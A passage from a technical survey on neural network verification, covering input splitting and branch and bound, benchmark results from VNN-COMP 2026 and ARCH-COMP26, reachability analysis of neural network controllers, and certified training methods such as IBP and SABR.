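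Much of the recent speed comes from computing bounds for many parts at once on a graphics processor. β-CROWN, the method behind neuron splitting in α,β-CROWN, adds each fixed sign to the back-substitution through an extra multiplier β, so the tool doesn't have to solve a linear program for every part. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the underlying library can process up to hundreds of thousands of parts in one batch. For a network with five inputs, 100,000 parts are enough to cut every side of the box into ten, but with 784 inputs, 131,072 parts are only enough to halve 17 of the sides once. Memory can run out sooner on large networks because the tool stores adjustable slopes for individual neurons. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, those slopes took up more memory than the network's weights.

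### How many boxes a target error needs

Halving every side of a box with n inputs gives 2ⁿ smaller boxes. That is 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image. A tool can leave some sides uncut, but this helps little if the error depends on those inputs.

The total cost depends on how fast the error falls as the boxes shrink. Suppose that the error over the whole box is E, the proof needs an error of at most ε, and the tool cuts each side into k equal pieces. If error is proportional to box width, each small box has an error of E/k. The tool then needs k = E/ε, which makes (E/ε)ⁿ boxes. If error is proportional to the square of the width, k = √(E/ε) is enough, and the number of boxes is (E/ε)^(n/2). To reduce the error a hundredfold, a uniform grid needs:

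| Inputs | Error proportional to width | Error proportional to width squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 boxes | 100 boxes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 |
| 784 | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

Interval propagation usually belongs in the middle column. For example, its upper bound of 1 + w on the clipping network is too high by exactly w. Linear bounds on a smooth activation function such as tanh belong in the right-hand column, because the gap between a smooth curve and a line fitted to it over a short range shrinks with the square of that range.

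Linear bounds on ReLU networks fall in between. They are exact on boxes where no neuron is unstable. Where a neuron's input runs from −w/2 to w/2, the triangle's gap is w/4, so the error falls only in proportion to width. A tool that splits selectively can keep splitting only the boxes that cross a bend. In a five-dimensional grid with 100 pieces per side, a flat surface parallel to one face crosses 10⁸ of the 10¹⁰ boxes. Splitting only those boxes saves a lot of work, but it removes only one dimension from the exponent.

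A larger input set has the same effect in both columns. For a fixed target error, the small boxes must have a certain width, regardless of the size of the set they cover. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ, provided that the network behaves similarly in the new region. With five inputs, this means 32 times as many boxes, which a fast tool may be able to handle, but with hundreds of inputs that all matter, no increase in computing speed could make up for the growth.

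These counts assume that every part of the set needs the same precision. Where the network's output is far from the limit, ε is large and a few big boxes are enough. If the network is sensitive to only a few of its inputs, n in these formulas is effectively the number of those inputs.

### From grids to boundaries

Early partitioning methods analyzed every cell of a grid. MaxSens, a reachability method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, divides the input space into small cells, encloses the outputs of each, and takes the union, as Liang and colleagues describe. ReluVal, which Liu and colleagues class as a combination of search and reachability, bisects an input range only when its bounds on that part fail to prove the property.

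Set-boundary analysis also reduces the number of boxes, by analysing only the inputs on the boundary of the input set to show that all outputs are safe. This works if the network maps its input set one-to-one onto its reachable set and both the map and its inverse are continuous, because the boundary of the input set then maps onto the boundary of the reachable set. The safe set must also have no holes, because outputs from the interior could otherwise fall into a hole while the boundary's outputs stay safe. Boxes and other convex sets have no holes.

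Liang and colleagues tested the idea on a network from the MaxSens paper, with two inputs, five tanh neurons and two outputs. The input set was the square [0, 1]². Interval bounds could not prove the safety property without partitioning, whether the tool analysed the whole square or only its edges. They then compared dividing the whole square into 10,000 smaller squares with dividing its edges into 400 pieces, and found that the 400 pieces were enough for the proof.

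The saving is smaller with more inputs. A grid with k pieces per side has kⁿ boxes, while the boundary has 2n faces of kⁿ⁻¹ pieces each, so the grid has k/(2n) times as many pieces as the boundary. For k = 100, that ratio is 25 with two inputs and 10 with five. With 784 inputs, the boundary has fewer pieces than the grid only if k is more than 1,568.

The conditions are also restrictive. A network can be one-to-one and continuous in both directions only if its reachable set has as many dimensions as its input set, which rules out an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs. Liang and colleagues check the condition by showing with interval arithmetic that the determinant of the network's matrix of derivatives is never zero. Because ReLU networks have no derivative at their bends, the check does not apply to them.

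If a network fails the condition on the full input set, the method looks for regions where the condition holds. For a second tanh network with two inputs, Liang and colleagues divided the input set into 40,000 small squares and confirmed the condition on 31,473 of them, or 79%. The tool can leave these squares out of the output analysis, but it must first compute the determinant on all 40,000.

### Better order, reused conflicts and clipped boxes

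Other work keeps branch and bound but tries to reduce the number of parts analysed. Oliva, the tool presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), first examines the parts it estimates are most likely to contain a counterexample. It bases the estimate on how many splits produced the part and how far the computed bound is on the wrong side of the limit. One version always takes the part with the highest estimate, while another sometimes takes a lower-ranked part early in the search, in case the estimate is misleading.

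In an example from the paper, Oliva finds a counterexample after five bound computations, while the usual first-come order needs seven. On 690 queries about five classifiers, Zhang and colleagues report speedups of up to 25 times for MNIST and 80 times for CIFAR-10. The method helped most when the property was false. If a property is true, the tool has to clear every part from the list whatever order it follows. Better ordering can therefore show sooner that a network is unsafe, but it does little to speed up a proof over a large input set.

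A tool can also save work by recording which combinations of neuron signs it has ruled out, such as an inactive first neuron with an active second one in the clipping network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) calls such a combination a conflict. Its method stores conflicts from one query and uses a logic solver to skip the same combinations in later queries.

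A combination ruled out on a large input set is also impossible on any smaller set inside it. A verifier can therefore reuse these conflicts when it splits a box into halves or moves to a smaller radius. It cannot safely reuse them on a larger set, which may contain inputs that produce the forbidden combination. Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on input splitting, the search for an image's robust radius, and explanations of a network's decisions. The largest speedup was 1.9 times, which is useful, but doubling the radius of a five-dimensional box can increase the computation by a much larger factor.

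Clipping goes further by discarding regions without splitting them off first. At radius 2, the clipping network's input runs from −1.5 to 2.5. The usual linear bounds give y ≤ 0.625(x + 1.5), which reaches 2.5 at x = 2.5 and so does not prove that y stays below 1.5. But the same line is below 1.5 wherever x < 0.9, so the tool can discard that region and compute new bounds on [0.9, 2.5]. There the first neuron is always active, and the usual rule gives the second neuron's lower line a slope of 1. The new bound is y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves the property with two bound computations and no split.

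The developers of α,β-CROWN added a method of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, to their 2025 competition entry. It works with input splitting and with neuron splitting. The developers report, in a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, that it can reduce both problem size and running time by more than 50% when verifying networks used in stability proofs for controllers.

### What an unfinished run leaves behind

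A run that reaches its time limit can still give useful partial results. Every part of the input set that branch and bound has proved lies inside the preimage of the acceptable outputs, which is the set of all inputs for which the network gives an acceptable output. After the first five bound computations in the table for the clipping network, the tool has proved the property on [−0.5, 1], or 75% of the input set, and only [1, 1.5] remains unproved. The designer of a controller could let the network act only in the proved region and use a simpler controller elsewhere.

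A tool can decide most of the input volume and still leave undecided many of the situations the system will meet. The undecided parts are often near the limit of acceptable behaviour, where a counterexample is most likely, and the system may operate there much of the time.

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If Marzari and colleagues' test covers 99% of a box's volume, the other 1% can still span a wide range of inputs. In a five-dimensional box, a smaller box with 1% of the volume is about 40% as wide in every dimension, and with 784 inputs it is 99.4% as wide. A bound on volume therefore does very little to limit how wide a dangerous region could be.

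*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some entrants also give statistical answers. NNV and its Python successor n2v can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs and computes an output range that should contain the result for a new random input with a chosen probability. The NNV team says that this scales better to large networks and inputs. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation. If the range it finds contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

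### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total, and the organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 queries, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in about two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

The benchmarks below vary in network size, number of inputs and input-set size. The results are from α,β-CROWN. Where Ladner and colleagues give no time limit per query, the time listed is the benchmark's total budget divided by its number of queries.

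| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input set | Time per query | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | wide ranges of distance, angle and speed | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | [−2, 2]² | about 600 s | 20 | 12 | 0 |
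| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | for robustness, 2–16 inputs changed by 5–40% | about 350 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | pixel ranges from camera movements such as 0.00001 m | about 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one and all input values | about 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
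| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | a small box around each image | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | radius 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The lattice networks come closest to contradicting the claim that large networks can be verified only on small input sets. Some have 67 million parameters, the input set is a square with sides of length 4, and five tools solved all 32 queries. But these networks have only two inputs and a special structure that suits fast verification. Many of their weights are zero because each network is several separate computations rearranged into one fully connected network. These results show that a high parameter count and a wide input set do not by themselves make verification infeasible.

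Tools have advanced on VGG16 since 2020, when Tran and colleagues analysed it only along very short line segments. The 2026 queries include some in which all 150,528 input values can vary. The benchmark's description gives no radius, so the 18 proofs are evidence about the network size and number of inputs that tools can handle, but not about the width of the box.

A small number of inputs doesn't guarantee success either. One benchmark on the stability of a simulated drone uses a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The input sets are ring-shaped regions around the target state. With about 27 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties. PyRAT and NNV proved none of them, though they found some of the 12 counterexamples.

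### ACAS Xu, the main case with wide input sets

The ACAS Xu benchmark has been in use since the first tools for ReLU networks, so results on it show progress on a fixed set of queries. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, giving 186 queries. When Katz and colleagues first tried such queries, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs didn't finish. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, taking at most 116 seconds per query. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 46 queries, for which the properties are all true.

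Splitting explains much of this success. SuperSimple, a baseline entrant, searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, but it never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Another entrant, Agate, splits the five-dimensional input box into many small boxes and uses interval propagation on each. It proved 85, even though its bounds on any single box are much looser than SuperSimple's.

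The comparison comes out differently on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple, no splitting | Proved by Agate, intervals and input splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 54 | 85 |
| Aircraft taxiing controllers | 4 | 59 | 14 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 418 | 161 | 162 |
| Small image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 21 | 0 |
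| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 121 | 120 | 0 |

Agate proved nothing on benchmarks with thousands of inputs, as expected from the arithmetic of halving. But there may be other causes, because its developer describes it as an early implementation, and it also failed on the taxiing controllers, which have only four inputs but much larger networks than ACAS Xu. The figures for SuperSimple are more informative. On the last two benchmarks, the winner's splitting and other refinements added only five proofs to SuperSimple's 141. On the two benchmarks with four or five inputs, they added 130 proofs to its 68.

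ACAS Xu suits splitting because its networks have few inputs and only 300 ReLU neurons each. Another benchmark in the competition makes earlier queries, including some from ACAS Xu, harder without enlarging the input set, by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, which also includes some of the original versions. NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. The width of the input set therefore isn't enough to predict how long a proof will take, even for a fixed function.

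### What the choice of benchmarks hides

The people who propose a benchmark choose its networks, input sets and time limits, and some leave out easy queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which is why SuperSimple has no proofs on either. For the vision transformer benchmark, its proposers also removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample.

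A benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provably robust shows how much the choice of queries can change the share left undecided. Its author ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. He then chose 60 queries of varying difficulty, three in ten of them from those that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 undecided, or 37%. Only the 5% figure describes ordinary test images at the radii the author chose.

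The choice of benchmarks can also make the tools look better. Each benchmark normally has a total time limit of six hours, which discourages queries that need hours each. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and they have little reason to vote for one that their tools can't handle. Many of the benchmarks are public and several years old, and most teams can adjust their settings for each one. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks.

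The share of queries solved also counts both proofs and counterexamples. Of the 3,164 answers from α,β-CROWN, 1,182 were counterexamples, which earn as many points as proofs. Since a larger input set is more likely to contain a counterexample, a tool may score higher while proving less. In the traffic-sign benchmark, which allows pixel changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 queries (80%), all with counterexamples. No tool proved any property in this benchmark.

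Even the number of proofs can include false ones, because the organisers can penalise a false proof only if they know the correct answer or another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the vision transformer benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the images with known counterexamples. The table above therefore uses α,β-CROWN's figure of 123.

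Hardly any benchmarks repeat the same query at several radii. The traffic-sign benchmark does, but it produced no proofs, so it can't be used to measure how the number of proofs falls as the radius grows. The benchmarks that cover a whole operating range have only two to six inputs. Those with thousands of inputs mostly use narrow boxes around individual images, or let only a few inputs change by much.

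## Feedback control, where each output set becomes the next input set

The verification queries so far mostly concern a single pass through a network. A network that controls something runs repeatedly, and each command it produces affects its later inputs. Engineers call the controlled system, such as a car or a pendulum, the plant. Its state is the list of numbers describing it at one moment, such as position and speed. At the start of each control period, the network takes the state as input and computes a command, which usually stays fixed until the next period. The plant's equations of motion then determine the next state from the current state and the command.

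To prove a property of every possible run, a tool tracks sets of states instead of single states. It starts with the initial set, which contains every state the system may start in. It computes a set that encloses the commands the network can produce on the initial set, then one that encloses the states the plant can reach under those commands. This enclosure of the plant's states is the input set for the next period. The tool proves safety if no enclosure up to a chosen time, the horizon, contains an unsafe state. The designer chooses only the first input set, and the size of every later one depends partly on the tool's error.

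### Where the extra width comes from

The wrapping effect is the excess a tool adds when it re-encloses a set in a fixed shape at each step. It can occur in a linear plant with no network. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and the tool stores sets as upright boxes. A rotated square stands on its corner, so the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true set has made a full turn and is the original square again, but the tool's box is 16 times as wide, whatever the size of the original square.

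*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) calls this kind of excess "shape mismatch error" and distinguishes it from propagation error, which comes from relaxing the network and compounds across layers.

A tool can also add width by storing the state and the command as two unrelated sets. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller sets u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x lies between −r and r, then u lies between −0.5r and 0.5r. Adding the two ranges gives −1.5r to 1.5r, because the tool pairs the highest state with the highest command, which never occur together. After ten steps, the enclosure is about 58 times as wide as the initial set, while the true set has shrunk about a thousandfold. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello,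 Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives this as the reason tools that bound a single network accurately can return coarse results in a loop.

### A threshold in the initial width

In both examples, the enclosure's growth factor does not depend on its initial size. Initial size affects the growth factor when error grows faster than width, as with linear bounds on a smooth function, where the error is proportional to the width squared.

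As an illustration, take a system with one state variable that contracts any set of states to 0.9 times its width at each step. Suppose that the tool adds an error of 0.2w² to a set of width w, so the next enclosure has width

0.9w + 0.2w².

At each step, the contraction reduces the enclosure's width w by 0.1w and the over-approximation error adds 0.2w². These amounts are equal at w = 0.5. An enclosure that starts narrower than this shrinks towards zero, while a wider one grows without limit, even though the true system contracts in both cases.

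| Step | Enclosure, starting at 0.4 | True width | Enclosure, starting at 0.6 | True width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.36 | 0.612 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.139 | 0.860 | 0.209 |
| 20 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 6.53 | 0.073 |
| 25 | 0.124 | 0.029 | 1.4 billion | 0.043 |

The growth is slow at first. The enclosure that starts with a width of 0.6 stays below 1 for 12 steps, so a tool could prove a property that tolerates a width of 1 for 12 steps but not for 13. A proof over a short horizon is therefore weak evidence that a method will work over a longer one.

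Splitting the initial set can bring each piece below the threshold. If the tool splits the interval of width 0.6 in half, each half starts with width 0.3 and shrinks. After 20 steps, the two enclosures together span at most 0.17, compared with 6.53 without the split.

Real systems rarely have one clear threshold, because they have several state variables and the error depends on where the set is as well as on its width. But the model shows how a modest increase in the initial set can make an easy proof impossible. Trapiello and colleagues describe the same tendency in practice, where methods that approximate nonlinear functions locally get considerably worse on large initial sets.

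### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to adapt the enclosure's shape to the dynamics. Entesari and Fazlyab use polytopes and choose new face directions at each step. They derive the directions from the network's and the plant's matrices, so the faces turn and stretch roughly as the set does. For each ReLU layer, they add faces where the ReLU cuts the set off at zero. Each face requires solving an optimisation problem. In a test with two state variables and six steps, their method solved 74 of these, while methods with four fixed directions solved 24.

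A tool can also analyse several steps at once. A linear plant and its ReLU controller form a single network if each state variable x passes through the layers as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Chaining k copies gives a deeper network that maps the initial set directly to the states after k steps. The tool never uses the enclosure from one step to compute the next, so shape mismatch can't accumulate. However, relaxation error builds up across many more layers, including the added ReLUs, which are unstable whenever a state variable can have either sign. Entesari and Fazlyab reduce this error with branch and bound on the initial box.

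Symbolic methods track how the command depends on the state. Trapiello and colleagues use symbolic zonotopes, which give every coefficient an identifier, and keep the identifiers from one step to the next. In the earlier example, the state is rβ and the command is −0.5rβ. Both contain the same β, so their sum is exactly 0.5rβ. However, each approximated nonlinearity can add a new coefficient, and a long run would accumulate thousands. Trapiello and colleagues keep at most 200 by replacing the least important ones with a new independent one, which loses some of the dependence.

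*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) keeps the dependence in a different way. It rewrites the plant's equations as a list of simple operations and replaces each nonlinear one, such as a sine, with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. The plant and the ReLU controller then consist of the same kinds of constraints, and a mixed-integer solver can handle several time steps as one problem. Each extra step adds another copy of the network and its binary variables. Sidrane and colleagues report that OVERT compared well with existing methods in running time and tightness on several classical control problems.

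Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of coefficients, so they can represent curved sets. For example, the points (β, β²) with β between −1 and 1 form a curve. An ordinary zonotope that replaces β² with an independent coefficient fills the rectangle around the curve, while a polynomial zonotope represents the curve exactly. Trapiello and colleagues also tried polynomial expressions and found that these reduce the error from linear relaxation but require more computation.

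The last remedy is to split the initial set, which is most practical when there are few state variables. Trapiello and colleagues limit the number of parts by bisecting only the initial coefficient that most influences the violated property. Their method also separates the width due to the initial set from the width due to over-approximation error. If error accounts for little of the width and the proof still fails, the property may be false, and more splitting is unlikely to help.

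### Early experiments

Early experiments used small networks and initial sets that ranged from extremely narrow to fairly wide. In the table, TORA is a cart on a spring, stabilised by a rotating weight, and the double integrator is a simple model of an object's position and speed.

| Method | System | Widths of the initial ranges | Horizon | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, approximate star sets | Cruise control, linear plant | positions 2 and 1, speeds 1 and 0.5 | 50 control steps | 9–19 s | proved for 3 of 6 speed ranges, false for the others |
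| NNV, approximate star sets | Cruise control, nonlinear plant | the same | 50 control steps | 278–372 s | false for all 6 |
| Adaptive polytopes | Double integrator | 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 steps | 10 s | much tighter than the rival enclosures |
| Adaptive polytopes | Quadrotor drone, 6 variables | 0.0002 to 0.1 | 12 steps | 214 s | tight enclosure |
| Symbolic zonotopes | Cruise control | positions 20 and 1, speeds 0.2 | 50 control steps | 0.1 s | proved |
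| Symbolic zonotopes | TORA | 0.1 in all four variables | 20 control steps | 1.5 s | proved |
| Symbolic zonotopes | Double pendulum | 0.3 in all four variables | 20 control steps | 5.1 s | proved after 19 splits |

The cruise control experiments in *NNV* tested whether a car keeps a safe distance when the car in front brakes. The exact method keeps every star set, and their number rises quickly over time. The approximate method replaces them at each step with one box that contains them all. The box was tight enough for three proofs on the linear plant. On the nonlinear plant, the tool found real counterexamples, so the failures there don't come from over-approximation error. The controller was trained on the linear model, and adding a small friction term was enough to make it unsafe.

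Symbolic zonotopes proved a cruise control property for a 20-metre range of initial positions of the leading car, compared with 2 metres in the NNV experiment. But the problem was also easier, because the leading car braked less sharply and the initial gap between the cars exceeded the safe distance by about 27 metres in the worst case, rather than 6.

The double pendulum is a better test of initial-set size. When the initial set was not split, error accumulated until symbolic zonotopes could neither prove nor refute the property. After 19 splits, they proved it for all 20 parts. On the quadrotor, Entesari and Fazlyab got tight enclosures in 12 steps, but three of the six initial ranges were only 0.0002 wide. Another method, which split the initial set into a uniform grid, timed out after 27 hours even on this narrow set.

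### The 2026 results

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying systems that change over time, with one category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that category's latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. One of them, CORA, uses polynomial zonotopes. For the plant, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added interval that contains the remaining error. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds and JuliaReach uses zonotopes.

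The table leaves out the fourth tool, immrax, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously, which changes the problem. It also leaves out an aircraft benchmark whose property is false and a collision avoidance benchmark with discrete time steps. If a benchmark has several controllers, the table shows the one that needed the most splitting among those without a counterexample. "Whole" means that the tool proved the property with no reported split of the initial set.

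| Benchmark | Widths of the initial ranges | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | positions 20 and 1, speeds 0.2 | 50 | whole, 3 s | whole, 3 s | whole, 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 0.01 in 6 variables | 30 | whole, 5 s | whole, 3 s | whole, 7 s |
| Unicycle | 0.01 to 0.05 in 4 | 50 | whole, 8 s | whole, 11 s | 21 parts, 7 s |
| Single pendulum | 0.175 and 0.2 | 20 | whole, 4 s | whole, 0.6 s | 12 parts, 4 s |
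| TORA | 0.1 in 4 | 20 | whole, 9 s | 12 parts, 3 s | 240 parts, 66 s |
| Double pendulum | 0.3 in 4 | 20 | unknown | 225 parts, 67 s | 72 parts, 825 s |
| Robot navigation | 0.2 in 2 | 30 | recursive splitting, 412 s | 640 parts, 135 s | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 in 6 | 50 | whole, 33 s | 1,024 parts, 3,466 s | only with widths of 0.008 |
| Spacecraft docking | positions 36, speeds 0.56 | 40 | unknown | no result | only with half the speed ranges |
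| Cart with a pole | 0.1 to 0.2 in 4 | 500 | only with 40% of each width | unknown | no result |

Of the 30 combinations of tool and benchmark, 12 produced a proof on the whole initial set, nine produced one after splitting, three produced one only on a smaller initial set, and six produced none. JuliaReach's smaller set for the quadrotor was 100 times narrower in each of six variables, so it had a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's smaller set for the cart with a pole had 2.6% of the original volume.

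A wide initial set did not always cause problems. All three tools handled the 20-metre range in the cruise control benchmark, where the initial safety margin is large. The choice of set representation also made a large difference. CORA proved the quadrotor property without splitting the initial set, in about a hundredth of the time CROWN-Reach needed with the set split into 1,024 parts. On the double pendulum, CORA's result was unknown, while the two tools that split the initial set succeeded.

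The spacecraft docking benchmark most resembles the width recurrence. CORA's simulated trajectories looked stable, but its enclosure grew explosively over the 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. The condition doesn't affect how fast the enclosure grows, so it can't be the whole explanation.

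JuliaReach's success with half the speed ranges is harder to interpret, because the smaller set may have helped by reducing the over-approximation error, by increasing the margin below the speed limit, or both. At the corner of the original initial set closest to the limit, the spacecraft starts only 0.007 below it. Halving the speed ranges raises this margin to 0.205.

The controller for the cart with a pole acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps may make the enclosures looser. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle must both stay within ranges 100 times narrower than their initial ones, so even a small accumulated error prevents a proof.

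The previous round used the same benchmarks, and the outcomes of the four returning tools hardly changed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 but proved nothing new. NNV took part only in the earlier round. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) reports that NNV split the single pendulum's initial set into 1,400 parts and took 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach finished in under a second without splitting. NNV also split two TORA problems, one into 384 parts and the other into 768, while the other tools solved both without splitting.

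The networks in these benchmarks all have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Proofs over wide initial sets can therefore fail even when the network is far smaller than the image classifiers behind the 2020 claim. But the plant's equations also add error, and the published results don't show how much of the growth in error comes from the network.

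## Networks trained to be easier to verify

Over-approximation error depends on the network as well as on the method. The two versions of the clipping network compute the same function, but interval propagation gives exact bounds for one and far too wide bounds for the other. Training can therefore reduce the error by favouring weights that keep the enclosure tight.

As a small example, let a two-class network compute h₁ = x₁ + sx₂ and h₂ = x₁ − sx₂, where s is a weight between 0 and 1. Let the right class's score exceed the wrong one's by

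m = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + 1.5 = x₁ + 1.5.

The terms in s cancel, so s has no effect on the output. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], the true minimum of m is 0.5 and the network is robust. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − s. At s = 1 this bound is −0.5, so the proof fails. At s = 0 it equals the true minimum. Ordinary training leaves s at its initial value because the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) doesn't depend on it. If the loss used the interval bound instead of m, training would push s towards zero.

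### Training on the bounds of a box

Certified training uses such a loss. In its basic form, called IBP training after interval bound propagation, it repeats these steps:

1. Take a training input, its correct class and a box of radius ε around the input.
2. Propagate the box through the network with interval arithmetic.
3. For each wrong class i, compute an upper bound uᵢ on that class's score minus the right class's score.
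4. Compute the loss ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(uᵢ)).
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this loss.

The formula in step 4 is the usual cross-entropy loss, with upper bounds in place of the actual score differences. It increases with every uᵢ, so it is at least as high as the true loss at every point in the box. In the two-class example from Mao and colleagues, the largest score difference is −0.3 but the interval bound is 0.6, so the worst-case loss is 0.55 and the interval loss is 1.04. Training can reduce the interval loss by making the network more robust or by making the bounds tighter.

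Interval bounds on an untrained network are very loose, so training usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the original version of this training needed hundreds of passes through the training data to increase the radius. Later researchers shortened this process by choosing initial weights that stop the bounds from growing at each layer.

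### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

The interval loss penalises a network for outputs it never produces. Adversarial training can instead underestimate the worst-case loss, because it trains the network on an input found by an attack, and the attack may miss the worst input in the box. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss while keeping it inside the box.

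Most recent methods combine IBP training with adversarial training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) describes SABR (Müller et al., 2023), which first uses an attack to find a bad input in the full box. It then propagates intervals only through a small box of radius λε around that input, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives IBP training, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the remaining ones, so that the intervals' overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

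MTL-IBP adds the two losses:

loss = α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack loss with one based on a "teacher" network. They first train the teacher on attacks, then train a second network to give the same class probabilities on attacked inputs as the teacher gives on the original ones. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, they varied α, the weight on the interval loss, from 0.0005 to 0.05. Reducing α raised ordinary accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain α certified accuracy dropped sharply. A small weight on the interval loss can therefore be enough to make a network verifiable.

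These mixed losses are not upper bounds, so a low loss does not prove that a network is robust. To prove robustness, a sound verifier analyses the full box around each test image after training.

Set-based training directly penalises the size of the enclosure. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) propagates zonotopes and computes a different gradient for each possible output, instead of one for the single output at the training input. The gradients point towards the centre of the output set, so following them shrinks the set. The trained networks can be verified in polynomial time. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* reports that each set-based training step takes longer than an ordinary one by a factor that grows with the number of generators. Its own method avoids this slowdown by using a difference of monotone subnetworks.

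### Which networks have tight interval bounds

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao and colleagues measure looseness by propagation tightness, the inverse of the tightness ratio, so 0.01 means the intervals are 100 times too wide. For ReLU networks, they compute it on an extremely small box, where no neuron is unstable. The measure therefore includes the looseness from affine layers but not the effect of neurons that become unstable as the box grows. On a small MNIST network, this small-box value was within 0.5% of the exact value up to a radius of 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1.

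If interval propagation is exact on two affine layers with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the signs in one row and one column of their combined d-by-d matrix determine all the others. For d = 100, only 199 of the 10,000 signs can be chosen freely.

Mao and colleagues prove that, for affine networks under several assumptions about the weights, reducing the extra loss caused by the box cannot reduce tightness. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, tightness depends strongly on the training method and radius. All the networks in the table have the same four-layer architecture. COLT trains with zonotopes and no intervals, and IBP-R adds a weak interval term to adversarial training. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

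| Training | Accuracy at 2/255 | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
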